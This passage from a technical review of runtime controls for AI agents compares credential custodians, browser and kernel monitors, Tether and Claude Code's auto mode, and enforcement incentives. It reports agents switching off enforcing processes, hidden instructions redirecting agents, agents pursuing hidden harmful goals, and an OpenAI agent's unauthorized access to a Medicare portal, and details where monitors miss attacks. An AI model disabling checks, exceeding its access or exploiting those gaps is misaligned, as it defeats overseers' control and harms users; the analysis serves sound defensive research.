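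Agents have reportedly switched off enforcing processes they could reach, so a monitor on the agent's machine needs privileges the agent does not have.

### Requests from a browser

Some banks and suppliers offer no API, so an agent has to use their websites as a person would. The harness then receives actions such as a click at a particular point on the screen. The same click can open an invoice on one page and send money on another, so a rule about clicks is nearly useless.

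*ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) moves the check to the requests that the browser sends to the website. Placing an order with a click or a keystroke produces the same request. The website's developers publish an "agent sitemap" that matches each type of request to a named action, such as "PlaceOrder", and policies refer to these names. At the start of a task, a language model selects the policies the task needs, using only the user's request and the policies' descriptions, and the user confirms them. A browser extension then checks every request and refuses those that no policy covers.

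If the order request doesn't contain the price, the extension reads the total from the checkout page and stores it until the order goes out. If the agent changes a quantity and orders before the page has updated, the stored total is wrong. Meng and colleagues reduce this risk with a small proxy that slows down the agent's rapid actions, but they note that a full solution needs the website's help.

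A rule that allows purchases under $50 also permits two purchases of $49. ceLLMate can count requests, so the user can limit the agent to one purchase. But Harlow's limit is on the total amount spent, so a count would be a poor substitute.

Meng and colleagues tested enforcement with 12 scripts that behaved like a fully hijacked agent on GitLab, a site for managing code. The extension blocked all 12. Every attack required an action that the policy did not allow, so the test measured coverage, not the quality of the policy. For example, the extension would let through a harmful comment if the policy allowed comments. It made a series of page visits take 7.25% to 15% longer, depending on the length of the sitemap.

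Choosing policies was harder when the policies contained numbers. The three models tested picked the right policies for at least 94% of tasks in every category. On the 32 shopping tasks that also required a value such as a price limit, they got everything right in 26, 27 and 31 cases. The user's confirmation matters in the cases they got wrong.

The same check could run in a firewall outside the browser, which is harder to bypass but coarser, and may affect other traffic. Building the check into the browser would be strongest, but the company would need the browser's maker to add it or would have to maintain its own version of the browser. An extension is easy to install, but it relies on no other extension interfering. It also covers only the browser, so the batch program from the script tool would bypass it.

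### Keeping the key from the agent

All these designs try to guard the routes to the bank. Those routes matter less if only the enforcer holds the bank credentials, because a script that finds an unguarded route still can't make a payment.

The simplest version is a proxy that holds the keys. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents at a healthcare company, reports an audit that found keys in start-up files, project folders and configuration files that any user could read. The remedy was a second container beside each agent, which holds the keys and adds them to outgoing requests, much as OpenShell's supervisor does. It also limits where requests can go, how often they are sent and how large they are. An attacker who takes over the agent can send requests through the proxy but can't get the keys. This only partly helps Harlow, because the proxy would still attach the bank key to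 a request for £2,400.

*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) ties each use of a key to one operation that a person has approved. It defines an agent as having reusable authority if the agent holds anything that lets it trigger more than one operation at a service. The protocol aims to let an agent trigger an approved payment without ever having reusable authority.

For Harlow it would work as follows. The agent makes its usual request, with a reference in place of the bank key. The custodian turns the request into a precise description *o*: pay Harlow Print £2,400 into a stated account, once, within five minutes. It also generates a random token *r* that works only once. The clerk's phone displays *o*. If the clerk approves, the phone computes

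β = H(*d* ‖ *r* ‖ H(*o*))

and signs β with a private key that never leaves the phone's secure hardware. H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that in practice no other text shares. The symbol ‖ means joining two pieces of data, and *d* is a fixed label that stops anyone reusing the signature in another part of the protocol. The custodian recomputes β from the operation it has received and checks the signature. If somebody changes £2,400 to £24,000 after the clerk's approval, H(*o*) changes and the signature no longer matches. If the agent submits the same approval twice, the custodian has already used up *r*.

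The approval also carries a key that the custodian needs to decrypt the bank key, so a thief who copied the custodian's disk could not pay anyone. Someone who controlled the custodian while it was making a payment could still read the bank key from memory, and preventing that takes special hardware.

The guarantee holds only if the description *o* includes everything that affects the payment, the phone displays it faithfully, and the agent cannot add anything afterwards. If *o* left out the account number, the clerk's signature would be valid for a payment to any account.

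Yu and colleagues leave the approval policy to whoever installs SUDP, so the clerk could approve the £2,400 and take Harlow to £5,600. The company would have to add the finance director's limit at the custodian, which is a convenient place because every payment passes through it. Yu and colleagues also allow approvals that cover many uses, which suit tasks such as reading a mailbox. These approvals can limit the number of uses, but capping the total paid would again require adding up the payments.

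A complete call took 1.21 milliseconds in the test, 0.76 milliseconds more than a direct call with the key. The test excluded the clerk's time and used software in place of a real phone, so the main delay for payments is waiting for a person.

Yu and colleagues argue that the custodian must be outside every component that the model's output can steer, including the software that schedules and makes tool calls. A custodian inside the harness would put the key back within the agent's reach. The platform's maker could still supply a custodian, but it would have to run separately from the platform.

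### Permissions that are too broad

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) limits what the agent may ask for. Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets a program act for a user without the user's password. The service issues a token, and the token's scopes list what it permits, such as reading a calendar. MiniScope arranges these permissions in a hierarchy and picks the smallest set that covers the agent's planned tool calls. It also sits between the agent and the service throughout a session, so the agent never holds a reusable token.

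There may be more than one smallest set of permissions, however. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope chooses a set by assigning weights to permissions but does not discuss whether two sets could tie. The question matters in practice because Google's catalog of 517 programming interfaces lists several scopes for some operations, and the developer can choose any one of them to authorize the operation.

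Scopes are also a poor fit for a payment limit. As *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains, a scope covers a type of operation but not its details, so a server cannot use it to tell one permitted action from another. A token for making payments works for both £2,400 and £24,000. MiniScope could keep the bank token from an agent whose task is to tidy spreadsheets, but if the task includes payments, something else has to check the amount.

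Other designs limit the damage from a stolen token. In *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a broker issues short-lived tokens that work only for the program they name, so no one else can use a copy. When the company revokes a token, the broker also revokes those that the agent passed on to sub-agents. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) keeps the agent's keys in hardware and can ask a person to approve individual actions. In *CapSeal* (2026), one broker issues permissions, carries out web requests and remote logins, and records them. This leaves fewer gaps between components but makes the broker larger.

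Custody covers only actions that need a key. An agent can delete the folder of invoices without one, so the company still needs a sandbox for files. Custody also fails if another copy of the key exists. Yu and colleagues cite an audit which found that 520 of 17,022 add-on packages for agents leaked credentials. The company should therefore have the bank cancel every old key and accept only the custodian's. A custodian can also add its own checks. The broker in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, for example, checks the target's current state just before it acts, and signs a record of each refusal and attempt.

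Once the bank accepts only one key, the company no longer has to find every route a script might take. Complete mediation is then realistic for payments, though not for all of the agent's actions.

### Agents on a vendor's servers

The purchasing agent from the earlier example runs on its vendor's machines. The company can't install a monitor in their kernel or force the agent's traffic through its own proxy, and it can add a hook only if the vendor provides one. If the agent runs a script, the company learns about it when a request reaches a system the company controls.

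That leaves the tools and the resources. The company can host the payment tool itself, put a gateway in front of it and keep the bank key with a custodian. The vendor's agent can then only propose payments. If the company instead connects its bank account directly to the vendor's platform, the vendor holds the token, and the company's only controls are the bank's daily limit and the power to revoke access.

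SUDP covers the case of a hosted agent whose user approves operations on a phone. The phone encrypts the approval for the custodian, so the vendor can relay it but not read it. The phone must first verify that the encryption key belongs to the custodian, because an impostor that received the approval and obtained a copy of the stored secrets could decrypt them. Sysdig says its product extends to agent platforms that its customers don't own, but the announcement doesn't explain what the product can block there.

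Information is harder to control than money. Zhou and Zhang observe that using a hosted service means giving it the data, and that permission to read a document need not include permission to send it elsewhere. To keep Harlow's bank details from the vendor, the company has to remove them before sending the invoice, because no gateway can stop the vendor's software from using what it has already received.

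### Encrypted and background activity

Even on the company's own machines, a proxy can't decrypt everything. Some programs accept only certificates chosen by their makers, so they refuse to connect through a proxy that substitutes its own. The company must then block those programs or let their traffic through unread. Decryption may not be enough either, because many websites send live updates over WebSockets, two-way connections that stay open, and often use their own private message formats. Meng and colleagues leave this traffic for future work, so ceLLMate would not protect a website that accepted payments over such a connection.

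ClawLess offers a way to control traffic without reading it. A rule can remove the agent's permission to send data out once it has read a sensitive file:

Read ∈ *P*(*e_f*, Agent, *t*) ⇒ □ ¬(Write ∈ *P*(*e_s*, Agent))

Here *e_f* is the file, *e_s* is an outgoing connection, *t* is the time of reading, and □ means "at every later time". The agent may use the network only until it opens the file. This rule protects the contents however the agent might encode them, but it would also stop an agent that pays invoices from contacting the bank after reading Harlow's bank details, so a separate component would have to send the payment.

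When an action runs in the background, its effects can come long after the check. A script can start a second process and exit, so the harness records the call as complete while the second process keeps running. Zhou and Zhang describe related cases, such as a sub-agent that continues after its parent has changed the plan, or a queued message that goes out after someone has withdrawn approval. A check at the start of the script can't account for changes made later.

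The custodian and the bank handle delays better because they check each payment when the money is about to move. If the batch program runs at midnight and requests payment to Harlow, the custodian can see that the clerk's approval has expired and refuse. But if the custodian has already given the bank an instruction dated Friday, the bank will normally carry it out on Friday without asking again. If the company learns on Wednesday that the invoice is forged, it has to cancel the instruction at the bank, because stopping the agent would not stop the payment.

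## Whether a separate enforcer knows enough to judge an action

An enforcer that receives every payment request still has to separate the good payments from the bad ones. Suppose the custodian of the bank key gets two requests, each for £900 to an account the company has never paid before. The clerk asked for the first payment, and the agent proposed the second because a forged invoice misled it. If each request contains only an amount, an account number and a reference, no rule would let the custodian reliably tell which payment is good.

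Some rules need little more than those fields. Help Net Security's *Google's $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a customer with a $149 order tells a refund agent to refund $10,000. A gateway outside the model applies fixed rules, including transaction limits, so it can refuse the refund without interpreting the conversation. Each agent also signs its changes to the refund ledger. The signature shows which agent recorded a refund, but not whether the customer deserved it.

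The limit on Harlow Print is a rule of this kind. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026), a mathematical study of enforcers for agents, uses a nearly identical daily cap per recipient as an example of a policy that code can check without error, given a trusted clock and a record of past transfers. But under a ban on emailing personal information to unapproved recipients, a fallible judge has to decide whether the text contains personal information. A fallible judge also has to decide whether a payment matches what the clerk wanted.

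### The best trade-off a rule can reach

An enforcer can miss fewer forbidden actions by blocking more actions overall, but then it also blocks more permitted ones. Ray uses the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics, to work out the best trade-off an enforcer can reach.

Let *I* be the information that the enforcer has before an action happens, and let φ(*I*) be the probability that its rule blocks the action. For an ordinary rule, φ(*I*) is always 0 or 1. The false-block rate is the average of φ(*I*) over permitted actions, E[φ(*I*) | permitted]. The miss rate is 1 − E[φ(*I*) | forbidden]. If the company will tolerate a miss rate of at most β, the lowest false-block rate it can have is

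*B*\*(β) = roc_*I*(β) = min E[φ(*I*) | permitted], over all rules φ with 1 − E[φ(*I*) | forbidden] ≤ β

No rule that uses only *I* can do better, and neither can a committee of judges that all receive *I*. The best rule ranks observations by how over-represented they are among forbidden actions, then blocks actions from the top of the ranking down until the miss rate is low enough. For the last observation it reaches, it may have to block only a random share of the actions.

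The theorem also covers better information. If *I*′ is finer than *I*, meaning that the enforcer could work out *I* from *I*′, then

roc_*I*′(β) ≤ roc_*I*(β) for every β

This holds because an enforcer with extra detail can always ignore it and apply the old rule. The theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement, since a new fact may be irrelevant to the actions the old rule misjudged.

These results assume that every action is either forbidden or permitted, and that the enforcer can only allow or block it. They also assume that the enforcer's behavior doesn't affect the mix of actions or the information about them.

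### A thousand payments

Suppose the company's agents propose 1,000 payments in a month and policy forbids 10 of them. The enforcer's only information about each payment is whether the company has paid the payee before.

| Payee | Forbidden payments | Permitted payments |
|---|---|---|
| New | 8 | 72 |
| Known | 2 | 918 |

New payees account for 80% of the forbidden payments and only 7% of the permitted ones, so the best rule blocks new payees first. An enforcer that blocks every payment to a new payee misses two of the ten forbidden payments (20%) and wrongly blocks 72 of the 990 permitted ones (7.3%). To cut the miss rate to 10%, it would also have to block half of the payments to known payees, chosen at random because it cannot tell them apart. It would then wrongly block about 531 permitted payments (54%).

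Now suppose the enforcer also learns which payments to new payees the clerk asked for. The clerk asked for 70 of the 72 permitted ones and none of the eight forbidden ones, so the enforcer can allow those 70 and block the other ten. It still misses 20% of the forbidden payments, but it wrongly blocks only two permitted ones, or 0.2% of all permitted payments. This reduction in wrongly blocked payments is the argument for enforcement inside the platform, which holds the clerk's request.

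However, the request doesn't help the enforcer catch the two forbidden payments to known payees. To reach a 10% miss rate, the enforcer would still have to block half of the payments to known payees and make about 461 wrong blocks. If those two payments took suppliers over their daily limits, the enforcer needs a running total to catch them. The company's own ledger could supply that without help from the platform.

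### When the agent reacts to a refusal

The assumption that the mix of actions stays fixed is doubtful for agents, because an agent that meets a refusal usually tries something else. Ray shows that two systems can behave identically without an enforcer, and have the same nominal error rates, yet behave differently once the enforcer is on. They differ because the agent in one system responds to a refusal with a new forbidden proposal, which the enforcer also has to catch, while the agent in the other does not.

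Ray also found this effect in tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks while exposed to hostile text meant to redirect them. Ray ran 389 combinations of task and attack with and without a small model as the judge. The attack succeeded only without the judge in 34 combinations and only with it in five. Those five attacks succeeded because a refusal had changed what the agent did next.

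Over a larger set of 949 runs, the same judge cut successful attacks from 45 to four, but it blocked 78% of all tool calls, and the share of tasks that the agent completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In one group of tasks, no attack succeeded with or without the judge, so the blocking there had no measured benefit. The agent and the judge were both small open models, and stronger ones would probably do better. A company that wants to know how much a judge will reduce task completion still has to run its agents with the judge switched on, because it can't tell from scoring old logs how the agents will react.

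### Who gave the instruction

Judges do badly when they see only an instruction and no history. Ray had 23 models and guardrail products score 132 bare instructions from AgentDojo, of which 97 were ordinary tasks and 35 were attackers' goals. With one of the better judges, a threshold set to keep missed attacks below 10% wrongly blocked 78% of the ordinary tasks. With a 5% target, the method could only block everything, whichever judge it used. One reason was that 35 attacks are too few to set a less cautious threshold. But some of the attackers' goals also looked like reasonable requests, which a judge has no good reason to refuse without knowing who made them.

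In a second experiment, Ray made 123 pairs of tool calls that differed only in the source of the instruction. The call, its arguments and the text of the instruction were the same, but one instruction came from the user and the other from tool output, which has no authority under the stated policy. A judge that received only the call would do no better than chance. With the source included, a 7-billion-parameter model gave the unauthorized call a higher risk score in 116 of the 123 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in 15 pairs and scored the two calls equally in the rest, while the smallest model scored them equally in every pair.

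The pairs are artificial, so the experiment does not measure accuracy on real work. It shows that a judge sometimes needs to know the source of an instruction to tell whether an action is acceptable, and that some models fail to use the source even when they have it. The theorem concerns the best possible use of information, so it is consistent with that failure. A particular judge can get worse when it receives more information, as Anthropic found when it gave auto mode's judge the agent's own prose.

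An enforcer outside the agent can receive this kind of context. Google's semantic governance policies check each call at a gateway against what the user asked for. According to Help Net Security, this check runs by default, even if the company has written no policies. In Google's example, a finance team's agent reads a planning document with a hidden instruction to delete draft forecasts. The gateway blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it.

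An enforcer can be outside the agent and still have the user's request, although Google's enforcer relies on the conversation it receives to distinguish the user's words from a document's. Google's enforcer also doesn't check responses that the model streams (sends piece by piece as it writes them), so agents that stream responses get no protection from it.

### Context from a compromised platform

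In the example of 1,000 payments, the enforcer cut its wrong blocks from 72 to two by trusting a "requested" mark on payments. If the platform supplies that mark, anyone who compromises the platform can mark every payment "requested". The enforcer's rule then blocks nothing, and all ten forbidden payments go through, including the eight it would have stopped by blocking every new payee.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that the information's meaning stays fixed. Once the platform marks everything, the mark carries no information, and an enforcer that accounted for this would go back to blocking new payees. The danger is that the enforcer keeps applying a rule tuned when the marks were reliable.

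Ray puts a bound on this kind of damage. Suppose a company has set its judge's threshold so that the chance of missing anything in a run of *H* actions is at most δ. If an attacker can change what the judge reads, but not the action, and this raises the judge's miss rate by at most η at any threshold, then

chance of a missed violation ≤ min{1, δ + *H*η}

With δ at 5%, η at 2% and 20 actions, the bound rises from 5% to 45%. Ray's measurements suggest that η can be far larger than 2%. When Ray altered the text given to 11 judges and kept the threshold fixed, the share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight judges and showed no clear change for the other three. The code that enforces a daily cap does not have this particular problem, because it does not read the altered text.

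A cautious company could use the platform's information to block more payments, but never to allow one that the enforcer's own rule would block. Even if the platform were compromised, that rule would still stop eight of the ten. But the enforcer would again stop the 70 payments that the clerk did request. To let those through safely, the company needs evidence of the request that the platform can't forge, such as the approval that Yu and colleagues have the clerk sign on a phone.

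Most of the facts that matter for a supplier payment have a source outside the platform:

| Question about the payment | What the enforcer needs | Source outside the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Does it take Harlow over £5,000 today? | the day's total | the bank's ledger, or the custodian's record |
| Does the account belong to Harlow? | a verified account number | the company's supplier records |
| Did the clerk approve this payment? | the clerk's approval of the exact details | a signature from the clerk's phone |
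| Did Harlow do the work? | the order and proof of delivery | purchasing records, or a colleague |
| Does "whatever came in overnight" cover an old invoice? | what the clerk meant | only the clerk |

An enforcer with access to the first four sources would have more information about the payment than the harness, which may have only the invoice and the conversation. To answer the last question, it would have to ask the clerk or rely on the platform's account of what the clerk said. But agents mostly do work that has no ledgers or supplier records, where the conversation may be the only evidence of what the user wanted.

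### System events and their meaning

For an agent that works on files and runs commands, the operating system is the obvious independent source of information about its actions. The kernel's record doesn't depend on what the harness reports, but it consists of events such as opening a file or connecting to an address. *AgentSight* (2025), which describes a tool for monitoring agents through the kernel, calls the distance between those events and the agent's purpose a "semantic gap". An engineer can read the source code of ordinary software to learn what it is supposed to do, but an agent's purpose is in natural language, and the agent decides how to carry it out as it goes. The relevant events are also mixed in with thousands that the machine produces anyway.

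*AgenticOS* (2026) argues that individual system calls, such as opening a file, reading it or connecting to a server, are neutral on their own but can do almost anything in combination. The paper therefore proposes an operating system that checks whether an outside effect fits the declared task, instead of whether a program may use a resource. It would give the agent a capability that works once, for one declared purpose. However, this check depends on the declaration. If a misled agent declares that its task is to pay the forged invoice, the payment fits the declared task.

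Policies also start out too vague for an operating system to apply. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "run tests before committing", a common rule for coding agents. Someone must specify which tests count before software can enforce it. The kernel can confirm that a test program ran before the agent committed its changes, but not that it was the right test.

One response is to combine the two levels. In *AgentKernel* (2026), a first stage considers the agent's identity, its purpose in using a tool and the source of its inputs, then lists the system calls that this use of the tool needs. A second stage loads the list into the kernel before the tool starts, so even a malicious tool can't make other system calls. *AgentKernel* argues that each level catches what the other misses. That seems right, but the kernel can enforce only the parts of the purpose that a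 list of system calls can express, which don't include the amount of a payment.

### How Tether infers what a command does

Tether, the Google DeepMind system, works in the other direction, using system events to build a description of what a command did. Sistla and colleagues give the example of an agent with access to a confidential inventory of a company's servers. The agent may read the inventory and upload harmless status reports to GitHub, but the inventory must not leave the company. In three commands, the agent uploads a report, overwrites the report with the inventory, and uploads the same file again.

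The first and third commands are identical, so a monitor that reads commands one at a time has to allow both or refuse both. The rules that Sistla and colleagues wrote for this case in OpenShell's and Cedar's policy languages would allow the third command. Tether labels every file and changes the label when the file's contents change.

| Command | Label on the report beforehand | What Tether infers | Decision |
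|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Public | upload of a public file | allow |
| Copy the inventory over the report | Public | copy from a sensitive file, so the report becomes Sensitive | allow |
| Upload the report | Sensitive | upload of a sensitive file | deny |

To find out what a command does, Tether runs it in a disposable layer on top of the real file system. The command can read the real files, but its changes go into a temporary folder. Tether records the command's system calls, and a local proxy holds each outgoing network request. Tether uses these records to infer a sequence of actions, which it sorts into 11 kinds, such as read, copy, delete and upload. If the policy permits everything so far, the proxy forwards the request. When the command ends, Tether either commits the changes to the real file system or discards them.

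The labels have an order, from Public through Internal and Sensitive to Secret. Let σ(*f*) be the label on file *f*. Let *T* be the label on the agent's own context, which rises to match the most restricted thing the agent has read. The symbol ⊔ picks the more restrictive of two labels, and ⊑ means "no more restrictive than". One of the sample rules allows an upload of *f* to an outside site only if

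*T* ⊔ σ(*f*) ⊑ Public

The *T* covers an agent that reads the inventory and then types part of it into a new message. Copies inherit the file's label, so one rule applies however many times the agent copies the file. The agent can still upload a different report that it made from a public template.

System calls show that a program read one file and then wrote another, but not whether any data passed between them. Tether treats the data as having passed, which errs on the side of blocking. This can go badly wrong when a command searches a whole disk for a word. The search opens every file, including the secret ones, so Tether treats the agent as having read them all.

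Labels also make it possible to prove properties of a policy. Sistla and colleagues wrote their policy language in Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs. They proved seven properties of the policy used in their tests, for instance that no sequence of actions, however long, can send data labelled Secret off the local machine. A language model helped write the proofs, but Lean checks them. The proofs cover only the 11 kinds of action, so if Tether misreads a system call and fails to record a copy, the inventory can still leave the machine even though the proof holds. To look for such errors, the researchers generated chains of file operations with known correct outcomes, carried them out in many different ways and compared the results.

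For the invoice agent, Tether could keep Harlow's bank details from reaching any site other than the bank, even after the agent had copied them into a summary. It could not yet enforce the daily limit, because it does not support counts or rate limits, which Sistla and colleagues list as future work. So far it also decrypts secure web traffic only for the imitation services in its tests, so it could not read the amount in a request to a real bank.

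### Tether against auto mode

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. MonitoringBenchHonest covers system administration, and LinuxArena covers software engineering on imitation production systems. In benign runs the agent did only its main task, and in harmful runs it also pursued a hidden goal. The researchers rebuilt each environment and replayed the runs one step at a time.

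They ran Claude Code's auto mode on the same material, using an open-source implementation with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge. One version had the default rules. The other also received Tether's policy, the lists that applied to each task, and a short explanation of the policy language.

| Benchmark | Monitor | Harmful runs missed | Benign runs wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 0 of 199 | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
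| | Auto mode | 26 of 199 (13.1%) | 77 of 218 (35.3%) |
| | Auto mode with the policy | 35 of 199 (17.6%) | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 0 of 145 | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| | Auto mode | 3 of 145 (2.1%) | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
| | Auto mode with the policy | 2 of 145 (1.4%) | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |

Across both benchmarks, Tether caught all 344 harmful runs and wrongly blocked 4.7% of the 1,590 benign ones. Auto mode caught 91.6% of the harmful runs and wrongly blocked 9.7% of the benign ones. With the policy, auto mode caught 89.2% and wrongly blocked 3.5%.

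Most of Tether's overall advantage comes from MonitoringBenchHonest. On LinuxArena, auto mode with the policy missed only two harmful runs and stopped a third as many benign runs as Tether did, which some companies would prefer.

Sistla and colleagues' 9.7% is a share of whole runs, while the 0.4% that Anthropic published for its employees' ordinary work is a share of tool calls, so the two figures can't be compared directly. If a judge wrongly stops 0.4% of calls, and its errors are independent, it will interrupt almost 10% of runs that are 25 calls long.

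Neither version of auto mode caught attacks inside scripts whose behavior the command line didn't reveal. Auto mode also sometimes allowed requests to sites outside the policy's list, even when it had the list, and its verdicts on the same run could change between attempts. Code can compare an address with a list correctly every time, but judging a script requires information about what it does, which Tether had because it ran the script.

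Auto mode's judge had the user's messages, which Tether lacks. Neither monitor's information is finer than the other's, so Ray's theorem does not predict which should do better. It does imply that the best rule with both kinds of information would do at least as well as the best rule with either alone.

The researchers partly made up for what Tether lacked by writing the initial labels and the lists of permitted files and sites from each task's description, while keeping the same rules for every task. If a task required the agent to write to a protected folder, they allowed it for that task. They did not use the hidden goals for any of this. In ordinary use, a person or another model would have to turn each user's request into labels and lists before the agent started, and mistakes in them would cause mistakes in enforcement.

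Tether's 74 wrong blocks show where it is hard for a separate enforcer to judge an action. In 50, the agent changed a protected system file that the task hadn't mentioned, sometimes because it was installing a package. In seven, it contacted a site that the task hadn't declared. Sistla and colleagues argue that Tether was right to flag these 57 and could ask the user instead of refusing, though a user who wanted the package might disagree. The other 17 came from broad searches that opened secret files, which Sistla and colleagues accept as a basic limitation of monitoring system calls.

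### The runs that Tether could not judge

The most important qualification to the 100% is that Sistla and colleagues counted only runs that Tether can model. They left out runs that depended on services they could not imitate and runs that they could not replay to the end. From the rest, they kept only those in which every action happened in the foreground and was one of Tether's 11 kinds. This excluded database work and processes that continue in the background. An accounts department keeps most of its records in databases, so an invoice agent might spend much of its time outside the tested range.

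The researchers also developed the policy using traces from the benchmarks they tested it on. A language model proposed rules, the researchers tried them on those traces, and they repeated the cycle until the policy had its seven proven properties and did not block too many benign runs. They report no results on runs left out of this process, so the error rates on new work are probably higher. Many of the harmful runs also resemble one another, because MonitoringBenchHonest has only four hidden goals.

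Finally, Google DeepMind, a competitor of Anthropic, ran the comparison. It built Tether, wrote the policy, chose which runs to count and tested Anthropic's judge through an implementation that may differ from the product. This doesn't make the results wrong, and auto mode's overall miss rates of 8.4% and 10.8% are within the range of Anthropic's own tests. But the comparison supports the fairly narrow claim that observing a command's effects catches things that reading the command does not.

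Some harmful runs leave nothing unusual in the system's records. An agent that is allowed to edit a program can put a flaw in it, and the kernel will record an ordinary edit to a permitted file. Sistla and colleagues report that no formal monitor could handle 28.2% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1% of LinuxArena runs, which need a language model to read the content. These could be percentages of all runs or only of those left over from the main test, because the sentence refers to each benchmark's runs in general but appears in a discussion of the leftover runs, and the paper gives no counts. If the figures cover only the leftover runs, the problem would affect a smaller part of each benchmark.

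Tether can at least intercept many of the remaining runs under a stricter policy that prohibits all background processes and database connections. This adds 36.3% for MonitoringBenchHonest and 71.5% for LinuxArena, though the denominator is again uncertain. But Tether stops these operations because it can't follow them, whether or not they are harmful, so the figures are weak evidence of how well it judges actions. It would stop an agent from looking up Harlow's address in the supplier database just as it would stop one from deleting the database.

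For attacks that depend on content, Sistla and colleagues suggest adding a trusted classifier, a model that reads the content and identifies the kind of action for Tether. The formal guarantees would then hold only when the classifier was right. The forged £1,000 Harlow invoice, which is within the bank's limit, would also get past Tether's labels, because paying it sends no confidential file anywhere it shouldn't go.

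## Conflict of interest when a platform enforces rules on itself

An enforcer with every relevant fact about a forbidden payment may still allow it if blocking it would cost the enforcer's owner more than allowing it would. A platform earns money when customers use its agents, and customers may use them less if the agents keep stopping. If a forbidden payment goes out, much of the loss may fall on the customer instead of the platform.

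### The platform's threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a proposed payment breaks the policy and *L* the harm if it does. Let *s* be the share of that harm that the platform bears, for instance in compensation or lost business, and *b* what the platform loses by blocking. Letting the payment through costs the platform *psL* on average, and blocking costs it *b*. A platform that counts only its own costs will therefore block only if

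*p* > *b* / (*sL*)

Suppose a forbidden payment does £5,000 of harm and blocking a payment costs the platform £25. If the platform bears all the harm, it blocks any payment with more than a 0.5% chance of being forbidden. If it bears a tenth, the threshold rises to 5%. A payment with a 3% chance of being forbidden does £150 of harm on average. A platform that bears a tenth of this loses £15, which is less than the £25 cost of blocking, so it lets the payment through. Over 1,000 such payments, customers would lose about £135,000, while blocking them all would have cost the platform £25,000. If the platform's share of the harm were below 0.5%, it would not block even a payment it knew to be forbidden.

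The formula assumes that every block costs the platform £25, including correct ones. If only wrong blocks did, the thresholds would be 0.498% and 4.76%, a change too small to matter much.

Blocking also costs the customer something, because Harlow Print may charge interest or stop printing. If a block costs the customer *c*, the threshold that minimizes the total cost to the platform and the customer is (*b* + *c*)/*L*. With *c* at £225, this is 5%, the same threshold that the platform chooses when it bears a tenth of the harm. With *c* at £475, it is 10%, so that platform would block too much. The platform is too lenient only if it bears a larger share of the cost of blocking than of the harm, a condition often missing from the usual complaint about platforms.

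The platform bears its share of the harm only if someone traces the harm to it. If the probability of that is *d*, the threshold for blocking becomes *b*/(*dsL*). A platform that bears a tenth of the harm, and has harm traced to it half the time, would block an action only if the chance of a violation were at least 10%. The platform partly controls *d*, since it writes the logs and decides when to disclose failures.

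### Where weak enforcement would show

A platform could act on this incentive through its default settings, its judges' thresholds, and what it logs and discloses. Some defaults and thresholds are public. When Microsoft announced Copilot Studio's outside check, the system treated no response within one second as approval. The sample policy in Microsoft's governance toolkit allows any action that no rule covers. Anthropic gave auto mode's judge a second stage that produces far fewer false blocks but more misses.

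All three choices favor letting the agent continue, as the formula predicts, but a commercial motive is only an inference. A deadline keeps a slow outside service from freezing a customer's agent. Claude Code's users had been approving almost every request, so they presumably wanted fewer interruptions too. Other defaults, some from the same companies, stop the agent instead. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification blocks the action if a policy crashes, and Claude Code refuses an action if the server reviewing the session returns no verdict. Anthropic also published the 17% miss rate itself, which it probably would not have done if it were trying to hide weak enforcement.

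Direct evidence would be something like an internal message showing that a company loosened a check because it was reducing sales. The companies' own accounts of these choices contain no such evidence, and the companies probably wouldn't publish it if it existed. The incentive therefore exists in principle, but how much it has changed any product's runtime controls is unknown.

Logs are harder for outsiders to judge. If a harness logged only the payments its check flagged, nobody could use the log to count the ones the check missed. The company would have to compare the log with its bank statement.

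### The Medicare portal

One well-documented case involving disclosure began in June 2026, when an agent researching medical spending in an internal OpenAI test gained unauthorized access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The access took place on 18 June in the United States, early on 19 June in eastern Australia. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the non-public data the agent retrieved consisted of aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that the portal holds no individual's private or financial data.

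OpenAI's security team had noted the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, Australian time, it emailed a Services Australia mailbox meant for security tips from the public. That was 83 days after the access and at least 29 days after OpenAI learned of it. The agency's staff found the email about 36 hours later, confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

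OpenAI said that validating and investigating the facts caused the gap between August and September. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company should have informed those affected much sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email. In the formula, *d* would have been close to zero if OpenAI had kept quiet.

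OpenAI did report it, though, and slowness alone is weak evidence of a commercial motive. Services Australia, a public body with nothing to sell, has in most cases taken longer than OpenAI's 29 days to report data breaches. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* describes an audit of 165 breaches that the agency reported to the privacy regulator between 2018–19 and 2024–25. It reported 117 of them, or 71%, 50 or more days after learning of them. The comparison is loose because the agency was telling a regulator and OpenAI was telling a victim.

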